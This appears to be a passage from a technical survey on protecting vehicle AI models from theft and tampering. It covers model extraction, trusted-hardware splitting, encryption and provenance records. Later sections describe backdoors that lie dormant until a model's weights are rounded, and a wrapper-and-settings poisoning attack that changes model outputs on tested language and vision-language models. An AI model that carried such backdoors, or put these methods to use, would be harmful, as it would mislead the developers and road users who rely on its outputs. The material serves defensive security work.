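An attacker can also build an approximate copy without finding the original weights. The attacker gives the model many inputs, records its outputs, and trains a new model to reproduce them. Waymo trains its student models from its teacher models in much the same way, but with models it owns.

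Companies that offer models over the internet can limit the number of queries or return less precise outputs. A carmaker has less control, because the owner can drive as much as she likes and record what the car does. However, the steering and the objects shown on the dashboard screen reveal only part of the model's output. Someone who has defeated the start-up checks may be able to feed recorded images directly to the model and save its full outputs, even if the weights never leave protected memory. A copy trained on these outputs would probably handle ordinary traffic well but rare events poorly, unless the attacker also had recordings of such events.

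Exact mathematical recovery is more ambitious. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines the aim as finding weights θ̂ that make the copy agree with the original for every possible input x:

f_θ̂(x) = f_θ(x)

The two sets of weights can differ and still give the same answers. For example, reordering the neurons, the small calculating units in each layer, doesn't change the answers.

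The method works because many networks use neurons that output zero until a weighted sum of their inputs rises above zero, and then increase in a straight line. Suppose one neuron adds 2 × max(0, 3a + 6b − 3) to the answer, where a and b are inputs. While the neuron is off, small changes to a and b don't affect its contribution. Once it is on, the answer rises by 6 for each unit of a and by 12 for each unit of b. By measuring these slopes, the attacker learns that b has twice the weight of a, and can then work out the constant from the point where the line bends. The attacker can't tell whether the original weights were 3 and 6 or 6 and 12, but the copy doesn't need the original weights because a different multiplier can make up for the difference.

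A real network has many such neurons, so the attacker has to find many bends, work out which neuron caused each one, and rebuild the network layer by layer. This depends on very small differences in the output. The attacks have therefore mostly worked on small, simple networks that calculate with 64-bit numbers, and Qaiss and colleagues say the attacks don't apply to the larger 16-bit image models they tested. Other researchers are extending the method to deeper networks, some image models, and cases where the attacker sees only the final label.

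Kurian and Aysu, of North Carolina State University, presented a defence at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. It makes neurons in the same layer more alike, so that the attacker has trouble telling them apart. During training, the developer adds a penalty for differences between the weights W_i and W_j of selected pairs of neurons:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ ‖W_i − W_j‖²

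The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The finished model runs as fast as before, and its accuracy changed by less than 1% in tests. According to NC State's *Researchers Unveil First-Ever Defense Against Cryptanalytic Attacks on AI*, attackers could extract the unprotected networks in 14 minutes to four hours, but failed against the protected ones after days of trying.

The defence lasted about a year. In November 2026, *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the protected neurons' weights could still be recovered and that the older attack was just sorting its measurements badly. It attributed two measurements to the same neuron if as few as ten of 784 weights agreed, which happened often once the neurons were similar. Comparing all the available weights, as well as the constant, raised recovery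 of the first layer from 0% to 100% on six protected networks. The largest error was about one part in five million.

They recovered only the first layer, but the defence's designers recommended protecting that layer, and attackers need it to reach the later ones, so developers shouldn't rely on this defence. The networks were tiny, however. The widest had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or about 54,000 weights and constants, and worked on images of handwritten digits. A large driving model is probably in little danger from exact recovery for now, but a small network that estimates a battery's charge might be closer to the sizes researchers can already handle.

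### What someone can do with a copy

A competitor with a copy gets the benefit of the original developer's recordings, labels and training without paying for them. It may not be able to put the model directly into its own cars, because a driving model is designed for certain camera positions and often depends on a particular chip. But it could use the copy to label its own recordings or to train a model that suits its own hardware. A partial copy has some value too. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, coming within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy with much less data than training from scratch.

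A stolen model loses value as the developer releases better ones, so it matters how easily the thief can repeat the theft. A key taken through a glitch might give access to a new version soon after its release, if the same weakness remains. A thief who relies on measuring emissions would have to collect and analyse new data for any weights that had changed.

The other main use of a copy is to design attacks on the original. With the weights, a program can calculate how each pixel affects the model's answer and search for a small change to the image that causes a mistake. The copy doesn't have to be exact, because an image that fools one model often fools a similar one. In the tests by Qaiss and colleagues, images designed on the copy fooled the original more often when the team had recovered more layers. They altered small digital pictures, so the results don't show how well a printed sticker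 would work against a moving car.

A copy also helps with membership inference, since some such attacks need the weights. Outside researchers want access too. Kühnapfel and colleagues argue that breaking into Autopilot lets independent experts look for privacy violations and exploitable weaknesses.

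## Encryption and isolated hardware on board

Encryption makes a stolen weight file useless without the key. But a vehicle has to decrypt its model to drive, so the on-board computer must hold the key or be able to fetch it. Someone who owns that computer can look for the key, or wait until the weights are decrypted and take those. Manufacturers can make both harder by handling keys and weights in isolated parts of the chip, but these parts are usually too small and slow for a whole driving model.

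### From storage to the accelerator

An encrypted model typically goes through four stages before it reaches the accelerator, the graphics chip or neural-network processor that does the model's calculations.

| Stage | What happens | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | The weight file sits encrypted in flash storage | The encrypted file, useless without its key |
| Unlocking | A key held in the chip's hardware decrypts the file's own key | The file's key, if the attacker's software is running at this point |
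| Loading | The processor decrypts the weights into main memory | All the weights, by controlling the operating system or tapping the wires to the memory chips |
| Use | The accelerator reads the weights and applies them to the camera data | Weights left in its working memory, or emissions of the kind measured in BarraCUDA |

In a good design, software can't read the hardware key and can only send data to a small circuit that decrypts it with that key. This prevents anyone from copying the hardware key, but an attacker whose software controls the computer can use the same circuit to decrypt the file's key. An attacker who gains this control through fault injection can therefore decrypt the file without breaking the encryption.

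Storage encryption mainly protects a computer that is switched off. Once the computer is running, the decrypted weights usually stay in main memory for the whole journey. The alternative is to keep them encrypted in memory too and decrypt each piece inside the processor just before use. *TT-SEAL* (Min, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach because the inside of a chip is hard to probe, while the memory chips and their wiring are exposed on the circuit board.

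Decryption takes time. A circuit that decrypts 2 gigabytes a second could decrypt a 4-gigabyte model in two seconds at start-up. But if the weights stay encrypted in memory and the model uses all of them 30 times a second, the circuit would have to decrypt 120 gigabytes a second.

### A shared key or a key for each vehicle

Putting the same key in every vehicle is the simplest arrangement, but anyone who extracts the key from one vehicle can decrypt the files of the whole fleet, including later versions of the model. The developer can't cancel the key without replacing it in every vehicle. If the chance of somebody extracting the key from any particular computer is one in a million each year, the chance of at least one extraction a year in a fleet of a million vehicles is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%.

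A developer can give each vehicle its own key while sending the same encrypted model to all of them. The developer encrypts the model once with a random 32-byte key, then encrypts that key separately for each vehicle. For a million vehicles, this adds about 32 megabytes of keys to one 4-gigabyte file, whereas encrypting the whole model separately for each vehicle would produce 4 million gigabytes. The developer can also withhold the next model's key from any vehicle that it knows an attacker has opened.

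Giving each car its own key protects later versions of the model and other owners' recordings, but not the version a thief has already decrypted, because every car holds the same weights.

### Locking a model to one chip

A chip can also generate its key from its own manufacturing variations, so there is no stored key to copy. When a common type of memory powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any software writes to it. Tiny differences between the cell's transistors determine the value, and most cells settle the same way every time. The pattern across the cells differs even between chips of the same design. Engineers call a circuit that uses such variations to identify a chip or generate its key a physically unclonable function.

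A few cells change between starts, but the key must be exactly the same each time. The manufacturer therefore assigns several cells to each bit of the key and stores correction data, which need not be secret, so that the chip can set each bit by majority vote. If each cell has a 5% chance of changing and the chip uses 15 cells per bit, a bit is wrong about once in 5.5 million tries. The chance of an error in a 256-bit key is then about 1 in 21,000 per start. Heat and age make more cells change, so a vehicle would need stronger correction than this.

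If a model is encrypted with a key that only one chip can generate, a thief who copies the storage to another computer can't decrypt it. This encryption protects much less against a thief who runs software on the original chip, because the chip regenerates the key whenever it needs to read the model. It also complicates repair, because if the chip fails, nobody can decrypt its storage and the developer has to supply a newly encrypted model for the replacement computer.

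### Why the whole model rarely fits

Running an entire model in a trusted execution environment can protect its weights in use, but the environment may have too little memory to hold the whole model at once. On many chips of the type used in vehicles, this environment would be Arm's TrustZone, which reserves part of the processor and memory for protected software. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) puts TrustZone's protected memory at 16 to 64 megabytes. A 4-gigabyte model is more than 60 times the larger figure, so the computer would have to load it in pieces.

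Software inside a trusted execution environment usually can't use the accelerator either. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on a desktop computer with an Intel processor and an Nvidia graphics card. ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, handled 289 images a second on the graphics card but fewer than 8 inside the trusted execution environment.

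Newer hardware removes some of these limits. Saini and colleagues note that recent server processors can protect gigabytes of memory, and Nvidia's H100 graphics chip has its own protection. But the H100 is for data centres, and a software update can't give a car already on the road a new processor.

Researchers have therefore tried keeping only part of the model inside the protected area. Some designs keep the first or last few layers there, while others keep the largest weights or a random selection of layers. ShadowNet scrambles most of the weights, lets the graphics chip calculate with them, and unscrambles the results inside the protected area. The designers generally assumed that the exposed part would be of little use on its own.

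### Rebuilding the hidden part

Zhang and colleagues showed that hiding only some of a model's weights in isolated hardware fails to protect it when the attacker can download a similar model. Many developers start from a public model and train it further on their own data. The attacker finds a public model with the same design, copies the exposed private weights into it, and keeps the public weights in place of the hidden ones. The attacker then trains this rough copy on the original model's answers to a small set of inputs, fewer than 1% of the number used to train the original.

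The researchers tested five kinds of split on three image classifiers and four datasets. For ResNet-18 on a set of 100 kinds of object, an attacker with no access to the private weights made a copy that was 15% accurate. With all the weights exposed, the copy was 82% accurate. The five splits gave very little protection, as copies made against them were still between 70% and 79% accurate. For ShadowNet, the attacker could recover 95% of the scrambled weights. The splits also exposed training data, raising the average success rate of membership inference from 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to between 58% and 70%.

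Running more of the model inside the isolated hardware improves protection, but the adjustable designs needed an average of 82% to 95% of the calculations there to match full protection against copying. At that level, most of the speed advantage of running part of the model outside is lost.

The fault lies in training the model first and splitting it afterwards, because by then the private data has influenced almost every weight. Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, splits the model before training. It leaves a public model unchanged and trains small private additions around it, so the protected area only has to hide those additions. Copies of TEESlice models were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies of fully protected models, while copies of models split in the other ways were roughly four times as accurate. On the desktop, TEESlice handled between 47 and 65 images a second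 in the ResNet-18 tests, which was much faster than a fully protected model but much slower than an unprotected one.

These results apply most directly to developers who adapt outside models. A developer that trains its own foundation model and keeps it private gives an attacker less to start from. However, the experiments assumed that the protected model outputs only a final label, such as "dog". A driving model outputs positions and paths, which probably give an attacker more information per answer.

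### Newer ways to split a model

*TensorShield* (Sun, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to protect an already trained model. The method looks for groups of weights that contribute a lot to the model's decisions and also make it focus on different parts of an image than the public model does. An important group that behaves like its public counterpart can stay outside the isolated hardware, since the attacker already has something similar. In one ResNet-18 test, protecting about 8% of the weights was enough.

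Attackers' copies of models protected by TensorShield were only 1.03 times as accurate as their copies of fully protected models. However, TensorShield's designers chose which weights to protect by simulating a particular attack, and a different attack might make other weights worth hiding. TensorShield was also slow on the phone-class board they used. ResNet-18 took 0.124 seconds to process an image of 32 by 32 pixels and 0.863 seconds for one of 224 by 224, though running the model entirely in the protected area took 3.8 seconds for the larger image.

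Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, split the weights themselves. Each small grid of weights W becomes a damaged grid B plus a secret mixture of shared grids P:

W = B + α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …

The graphics chip applies all the grids and some decoys to the image in a shuffled order. The protected area stores which results are genuine and how to combine them, so it can recover the correct answer with a few additions. The model's accuracy doesn't change.

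Copies of a model protected by MirageNet were reportedly only 0.56 times as accurate as copies made without any access to the weights. This shows that the decoys misled the particular attack tested, not that MirageNet is safer than hiding the whole model, because an attacker could ignore the scrambled weights and get a ratio of 1. MirageNet also removes noise using results calculated in advance, a shortcut that has since proved dangerous in other systems.

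### The attack on precomputed noise

Many split designs hide the values x that pass through the model by adding secret noise m before sending them to the graphics chip. The chip multiplies the sum by the weights W:

(x + m)W = xW + mW

The protected area then subtracts mW to get xW. This hides x well if the noise is fresh every time. But calculating mW takes as much work as calculating xW, which the designer wanted to move outside the protected area.

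The shortcut stores a few noise patterns n₁ to n_K and their products with W, then mixes them in new random amounts each time. In tests by Saini and colleagues on a language model with 8 billion weights, this cut the work from 70 milliseconds to 0.23 milliseconds per layer. The first word of a reply took 3.6 seconds, compared with 187 seconds when using fresh noise.

An example with only one stored noise pattern, (1, 2, 3), shows the weakness. The attacker controls everything outside the protected area, so she can send in zeros and see the noise by itself, perhaps (4, 8, 12) and then (5, 10, 15). The second number is always twice the first, and the third is three times the first. She then sends in (1, 0, 0) and gets back (6, 13, 18). Noise alone would have made the second number 12, so the protected area must have moved her 1 from the first position to the second. Repeating this for every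 position reveals the secret order, which she can use to unscramble the weights.

With ten stored patterns, the attacker needs slightly more than ten samples of noise to filter it out. Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer in about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. The copy was exactly as accurate as the original and ran 13 times faster because it no longer needed the protection. Storing more patterns only lengthens the attack in proportion. The attacker doesn't need a public model. The researchers ran the attack on their own simulations of the protection systems, not on a commercial product.

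The same shortcut can let an attacker change a model's results. Two systems, Soter and TSQP, check the graphics chip by mixing in test calculations for which the protected area already has the answers. They build these tests from a few stored examples, so an attacker can learn to recognise them, answer them correctly and falsify the other results. In a car, the falsified results could hide a pedestrian even though the model's weights and their signature remained valid. Research on defences has concentrated on theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers and found that about half of the defences dealt with stolen intellectual property, compared with a quarter of the attacks.

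| Design | Protection found | Speed | Hardware | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorShield (Sun and colleagues) | Copies 1.03 times as accurate as with full protection | 0.124 to 0.863 seconds an image | Phone-class board with 64 megabytes of protected memory | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights |
| MirageNet (Zheng and colleagues) | Copies 0.56 times as accurate as with full protection | 72% of the speed of a simpler split system | Not named | AlexNet, an older image classifier |
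| Precomputed noise (Saini and colleagues) | None once attacked; exact copy | 18 word fragments a second, against 240 unprotected | Intel server with an Nvidia A100 | Language model, 8 billion weights |

Other disguises have failed because of geometry. Each column of numbers in a weight table can be treated as an arrow. Shuffling the columns changes their order, and multiplying a column by a secret number changes the arrow's length, but neither changes its direction. For example, further training might turn a public model's column (3, 4) into (3.1, 3.9). Multiplying that by five gives (15.5, 19.5), which still points in almost the same direction as (3, 4), so an attacker can match the two columns and undo the disguise.

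In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) used this idea against several recent designs, including ArrowCloak, on models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Some of the designs add further noise and change their secrets regularly, and the attack exploits this by comparing several versions of the same disguised weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) reports another attack on ArrowCloak, which recovered at least 99.92% of the hidden order without querying the model. ArrowCloak added 46% to the running time of an undisguised split, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of on-device AI security.

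Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger disguise that mixes the columns. It made the attacker's copies about as poor as full protection does, but they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim it is secure in general. The earlier designs were broken quickly, so a carmaker shouldn't rely on a new one for the 15 years a car may be in use.

### Encrypting only some of the weights

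Selective encryption saves time by decrypting only the most important weights. Min and colleagues tested it on models compressed by replacing each large table of weights with a chain of smaller ones. Compression makes selective encryption harder because fewer of the remaining weights are redundant. An older method needed to encrypt about half of an ordinary ResNet-18, but encrypting more than 90% of the compressed version still wasn't enough.

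TT-SEAL measures how strongly each small table affects the model's output and its errors. It then searches for the set of tables that takes the least work to encrypt while keeping an attacker's copy within three percentage points of the accuracy it could reach under full encryption. This meant encrypting 4.89% of the weights for ResNet-18, and 6.46% and 15.92% for the other two models.

The researchers then used the copies to design misleading images. In one test on ResNet-18, images designed with access to nearly all the weights fooled the original model 98.7% of the time. Selective encryption reduced this to 6.6%, close to the 6.4% under full encryption. However, their attacker filled the encrypted gaps with random numbers, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attacker would have filled them from a public model. TT-SEAL needs to withstand that attack before a developer can treat encrypting 5%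 as enough.

### A delay budget for one camera

A camera running at 30 frames a second takes a picture every 33.3 milliseconds. Suppose preparing the image and planning the path take 10 milliseconds, and the model takes 16. Min and colleagues' timings for ResNet-18 imply that decrypting every weight for each picture adds about 58% to the model's time, which would bring the total to about 35 milliseconds, longer than the gap between pictures. Selective encryption adds about 2.8%, for a total of about 26 milliseconds. (The paper describes the 58% as decryption's share of the total time, but its detailed timings give a share of about 37%.) *Amulet* (2025), which disguises the whole model and includes a mathematical proof that the disguised weights reveal nothing about the originals, reports times up to 4.8 times those of an unprotected graphics chip.

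| Protection | Model | Whole frame | Compared with 33.3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 ms | 26.0 ms | 7.3 ms to spare |
| Selective encryption | 16.4 ms | 26.4 ms | 6.9 ms to spare |
| Full encryption in memory | 25.3 ms | 35.3 ms | 2.0 ms too slow |
| Amulet, at its slowest | 76.8 ms | 86.8 ms | 53.5 ms too slow |

The percentages would differ in a real vehicle. Min and colleagues used a prototype processor running at 100 megahertz, and a chip with a fast decryption circuit beside its memory could do much better. The computer could also start on each picture before finishing the previous one, which would maintain the frame rate but not speed up any single decision. At 30 metres a second, a motorway speed, a car travels about 26 metres in the 0.863 seconds that TensorShield needed for its larger images.

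A developer might do better to protect a small part of the system fully. For example, a model that checks whether the driver is awake a few times a second could perhaps run entirely inside the trusted execution environment, while the main driving model relies on encryption and secure boot.

### Documented features and tested ones

A security feature listed in a chip's specification may not work as well as the manufacturer intended. For example, the Nvidia Tegra X2's secure boot failed when Bittner and colleagues tested it.

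The start-up check also failed in the TU Berlin team's work on Tesla's computers, but the team did not report decrypting a model. It is therefore still unclear whether the protected memory for the weights would stop a determined thief.

Researchers have thoroughly attacked the mathematics of the split designs, but TensorShield ran on a phone-class board, TEESlice on a desktop and TT-SEAL on a prototype chip, not on a vehicle's computer. Most of this research also assumes that the trusted execution environment is perfect and leaves out side channels, although a car owner has physical access to the hardware and could attack it directly.

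### Repair, resale and scrapping

A deleted video could survive on the Berlin team's second-hand board because deleting a file often removes only the record of its location. Overwriting the file may not erase it either, since flash storage writes new data to different cells to spread wear and can leave the old copy in place.

Destroying the encryption key is faster and more reliable than deleting the recordings themselves. If the on-board computer encrypts all its recordings with one 32-byte key, erasing those 32 bytes makes every recording unreadable, including forgotten copies. This works only if the key exists nowhere else and the computer can erase it permanently. A key fixed in the hardware can't be erased, so the designer should use it to protect a second, replaceable key and erase that one.

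What the computer should erase depends on whether the vehicle is being resold or scrapped. At resale, it should destroy the keys to the previous owner's recordings and accounts but keep the driving model, which the new owner still needs. At scrapping, it should also erase the model weights and its own credentials. The owner's data needs separate keys from the weights and credentials. Otherwise, a seller who erases her travel history will also disable the car's driving functions.

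A computer that no longer starts can't erase anything, but the developer can still revoke its credentials so that the server stops accepting the key the computer uses to identify itself. Otherwise, anyone who extracts that key, as the Berlin researchers could, may be able to pose as the vehicle and request new models. Revocation doesn't remove weights already on the board, and it works only if somebody tells the developer that the computer has left service, which a breaker's yard has little reason to do.

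Credentials that expire every few months would reduce dependence on breakers. A car that spent the winter in a garage could keep driving on its existing model and renew its credentials before receiving a new model.

If the developer binds each model to one chip, repair becomes harder, because an independent workshop can't simply fit a used computer from another car. The developer could let the workshop register the used computer after the key server has revoked its old identity and the computer has erased the previous owner's keys. The developer would have to run this service for as long as the vehicles last, since closing the key server could leave an otherwise sound car without a usable replacement computer.

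## Provenance records for data and models

A provenance record is a verifiable account of where data or a model came from and what people and programs did to it afterwards. Without one, a developer can encrypt a model and lock it to one chip but still not know for certain which recordings it was trained on. These records are most useful after something has gone wrong, for example when a developer learns that a labelling firm was dishonest and has to find every model trained on its labels.

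### Building a record step by step

Suppose a rail operator trains a model to find cracked rails in 2 million images. It could build the record as follows.

1. **Dataset.** A program computes a 32-byte hash of each image and writes the hashes in a list of about 64 megabytes. It then hashes the list. Changing any image changes its line in the list, and therefore changes this final hash, D.
2. **Labels.** The labelling firm signs a statement containing D, the hash of its label file, the version of its labelling program and the instructions it followed.
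3. **Training.** The computer platform that runs the training records D, the hash of the labelling statement, the code, the settings, the software libraries and any outside model it started from. The platform signs this training record.
4. **Model.** A signing program lists the hash of every file in the finished model, adds the hash of the training record, and signs the whole list.

Anyone who receives the model can then follow its references back to the training record, and from there to the labels and the images.

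In *AI Data Security* (2025), the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain recommend that the original data be signed, and that each later revision be signed by the person who made it. If a developer permanently crops or flips an image, the new version should get its own entry in the provenance record. The entries should be kept in an append-only database, which lets people add records but not alter old ones.

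*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it between training and release, and signing it again after every conversion. Transport developers need the second signature because they often shrink a model to fit an on-board computer. Shrinking changes the weights and therefore the hash, so without a new signature the provenance record would not cover the version installed in the vehicle.

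### Finding a swapped dataset

Suppose an employee replaces 500 of the rail images after the labelling firm has signed. When the training platform hashes the dataset, the result no longer matches D. The NSA advises developers to abort training if the database fails its check, then audit the whole database. Comparing the old and new lists shows which 500 images changed.

If the employee swaps the images after training, the model is unaffected, but the stored dataset no longer matches the training record. Someone might do this to hide what the model was trained on. Rewriting the list of hashes wouldn't hide the swap, because the signed training record still contains D, and changing that record requires the platform's private key.

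The check can't detect images that were already bad when the firm first signed them. In the attack by Parsons and Li, for example, the recordings are genuine and the labels correct, so every hash and signature would be valid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) also warns that hashes and signatures can't reveal changes that someone made before publishing the data. The record still makes the clean-up faster, since the developer can search its training records for D and find every model that used the bad images.

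Relying on a training record also means trusting the platform that produced it. The record lists only the data that the platform recorded, and a training program could fetch extra images from elsewhere unless the platform blocks it. An auditor may be unable to check the record by repeating the training and comparing hashes, because graphics chips often add numbers in a slightly different order each time. This changes the rounding, and a difference in one weight changes the hash. CoSAI therefore treats each record as a claim by a named party. The recipient decides which parties to trust, and stops trusting any that make a false claim.

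Append-only records can also conflict with privacy. If a driver asks a developer to delete a clip, the developer can remove the recording and keep its hash. An auditor could then confirm that another copy of the clip matches the record, but could no longer inspect the deleted recording for poisoning.

### What each tool proves

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), now in version 1.2, is a specification for recording how software was built. The levels in its *Build* track differ mainly in how hard the record is to forge. At level 1 a record exists, but forging it is trivial. At level 2 a hosted platform signs the record, which deters employees who could lose their jobs over a deliberate forgery. At level 3 the platform also keeps its signing key away from the code it runs and stops one build job from influencing another.

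SLSA Level 3 is the right aim for training because engineers write the code that the platform runs. However, SLSA was designed for software builds, whereas a training run can last weeks, and engineers may stop it, change a setting and restart from a saved copy. Each saved copy and changed setting is a new input, so the provenance record is incomplete without it.

SLSA's records can use a format from in-toto, another supply-chain project. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines a statement as a link between the hash of a named file and a particular type of claim about it. The claim might be "this platform trained the model" or "this model passed the night-time test". in-toto's *Specifications* lists version 1.0 of the framework as stable, and GitLab's update notice *Go* shows the accompanying code at version 1.2.0.

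The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has built a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommended signing models during training and checking the signature at every use. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) described the file format, in which one signature covers the hashes of all the files in a model. The October 2025 release, *model-signing 1.1.1* (Sigstore, 2025), was still labelled "alpha", which usually means early-stage software.

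The tool can work without a permanent private key. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes, the training program proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A log then records the signature, so a company that watches the log can spot an insider signing models in its name. The format also allows a private log, which would suit a carmaker that does not want competitors to see when it signs new models.

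An AI bill of materials lists what a system contains, including its models, datasets and software. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for such a list in May 2026. These include hashes for models and datasets, where the data came from, how people labelled it, and which earlier model a developer started from. Whoever compiles the list may enter "unknown" for a model hash they can't obtain, so a buyer should check how many entries are marked that way. The group considered including a system's level of autonomy but left it out, so a buyer may need other documents to learn whether a model advises a track inspector or brakes a train.

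These lists supplement ordinary software inventories, for which CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) gives the current general requirements. The G7 group acknowledges that a list alone does little for security. It becomes useful when a program compares it with newly reported vulnerabilities and alerts the operator to the trains or ships that contain the affected component.

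| Tool | Current version | What a valid record proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLSA build record, level 2 or 3 | 1.2 | A known platform recorded these inputs for this job | Whether the inputs were good |
| Signed in-toto statement | Framework 1.0 | A known party made this claim about this file | Whether the claim is true |
| OpenSSF model signature | Tool 1.1.1 | Nobody has changed these files since signing | What happened before signing |
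| Signed AI bill of materials | G7 list of May 2026 | What the author says the system contains | Whether the list is complete |

In a draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif argues that model signing leaves out the origin of training data, while bills of materials record it without cryptographic proof. The G7 list partly addresses this by calling for authors to sign the bill of materials. A developer still needs to link the model's signature to the bill of materials, for example by putting the hash of the training record in both.

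The clearest published adoption is by AI suppliers rather than transport operators. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The worked example there uses "dashcamnet", a model close to transport, but doesn't show that any carmaker checks the signature. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, so the signature wouldn't reveal tampering between training and signing. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Google's Kaggle, another model-sharing site, that signs models automatically as people upload them, which has the same limitation.

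### Risks from outside components

Opening a model file can infect a computer. Pickle, a common Python format for saving models, stores instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and an attacker can include an instruction that runs any program they choose. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, report that more than 100 malicious models were found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. Others using the same weakness were still appearing there a year later.

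Safer formats store the weights but no instructions. Updating the software that opens the files doesn't always help, because the software may still accept old formats. Keras, a widely used AI library, added a safe mode after version 2.12, but Smith and Ingram note that it still used the older, vulnerable code for files from earlier versions. An attacker could therefore bypass the protection by making a new file look old.

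Attackers can also compromise software libraries. In late 2022, they uploaded a package named "torchtriton" to Python's public package index. The AI library PyTorch kept a genuine component of the same name in its own index for test releases, but Python's installer gave priority to the public one. The fake version sent the attackers usernames, files from users' home directories and environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords and cloud keys. A transport developer that installed it could have lost access to its fleet data as well as control of one engineer's computer. Checking the file against an expected hash would have caught the switch, which a bill of materials listing only the package's name would have missed.

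Public image collections have a similar weakness, because many are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the images. When a domain expires, someone else can buy it and put different images at the same addresses. The NSA says attackers can often buy enough of a dataset this way for about $1,000, and in some cases for as little as $60. If the list includes a hash for each image, anyone downloading the collection can discard any that have changed.

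Pre-trained models can also contain backdoors, including some that stay dormant until the developer shrinks the model by rounding its weights. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, turns 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1, so a tiny difference becomes a large one. An attacker can choose weights so that the model behaves normally at full precision but misbehaves after rounding. Smith and Ingram cite research that did this with object detectors. A developer that tests only the full-size model would miss such a backdoor, so it should repeat the safety tests on the version that will run in the vehicle.

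The 2023 *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and foreign partners, advise developers to treat imported weights as untrusted code. In practice, that means opening them on an isolated machine with no passwords or keys. The developer can then save them in a weights-only format, which removes any attached program but leaves any backdoor in the weights intact.

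### Harmful code around intact weights

A model runs with other code, often called a wrapper, that prepares its input and interprets its output. A settings file controls the wrapper. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) showed in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that an attacker can change a system's behaviour through these two files without altering the model's weights. The attack is "conjunctive" because it requires a matching pair of files.

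The attacker hides a harmless-looking text marker in the wrapper. The settings file contains two codes, one computed from the marker with a secret key and the other from the whole wrapper. When the system runs, the wrapper recomputes both codes and changes the model's answer only if both match those in the settings file. A reviewer who reads only the settings file sees two meaningless strings, while the code in the wrapper, read alone, could pass for an ordinary integrity check.

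The researchers tested 15 language and vision-language models, using harmless changes such as an added banner. In the five main tests, the change appeared in 91% to 100% of outputs without defences. It still appeared in 75% to 82% when the weights and other software were signed but not the wrapper and settings. It is unclear why signing other files would reduce the figure at all, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. On five of seven test sets, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, a drop that ordinary performance tests would probably have missed.

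The attack has a practical obstacle because the secret key isn't in the published files, and someone has to place it in the system where the attack will run. An attacker could leave out the key, but a reviewer could then find the trick more easily.

Vehicles have wrappers too, although Arif and colleagues did not test a vehicle. Suppose a detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.8, and the car is set to ignore detections below 0.5. Raising that threshold to 0.9 would make the car ignore the pedestrian without changing the weights or their signature.

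A signature therefore has to cover everything that can change what the vehicle does with a camera image. This includes the weights, the code that resizes the image, the thresholds, the list of object names, the code that turns the model's output into objects, and the libraries used to run them. One signature should cover the complete set, because if each file had its own, an attacker could combine new weights with an old settings file that also has a valid signature. Camera calibration is an exception because it differs from car to car. The workshop's equipment could sign it separately, and the fleet-wide signature could cover the limits on its values.

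Arif and colleagues reason that signing the whole bundle blocks their attack, since any change to the wrapper or settings breaks the signature. This holds if the signer is honest, but a malicious supplier can validly sign its own poisoned wrapper, so someone at the developer still has to read the code before approving it.

### Aviation's navigation databases

Aviation already has a quality process for data that could endanger an aircraft if it were wrong. An airliner's flight management computer uses a database of runways, waypoints and procedures, which suppliers normally update every 28 days. The standard for processing this data is DO-200B, from the American body RTCA, and its European equivalent is ED-76A.

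The standard covers the whole chain, from the organisation that supplies a runway's coordinates to the airline that loads them. Each organisation agrees with its customers on requirements such as accuracy, completeness and traceability. It checks the data it receives, checks that its own processing has not corrupted anything, and reports errors back to its supplier. The standard has three assurance levels, with stricter checks for data whose errors could cause more harm. Suppliers commonly use cyclic redundancy checks, short codes that reveal accidental damage. These codes don't stop an attacker, who can alter the data and compute a new code, so a model's record needs digital signatures as well.

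Much of this would transfer to training data. An image's label, like a runway coordinate, has a source and can be right or wrong. A developer could require its labelling firms to meet an agreed error rate, trace each label to the person or program that made it, and report mistakes back to the firms. It could also set stricter requirements for images of pedestrians than for those of parked cars.

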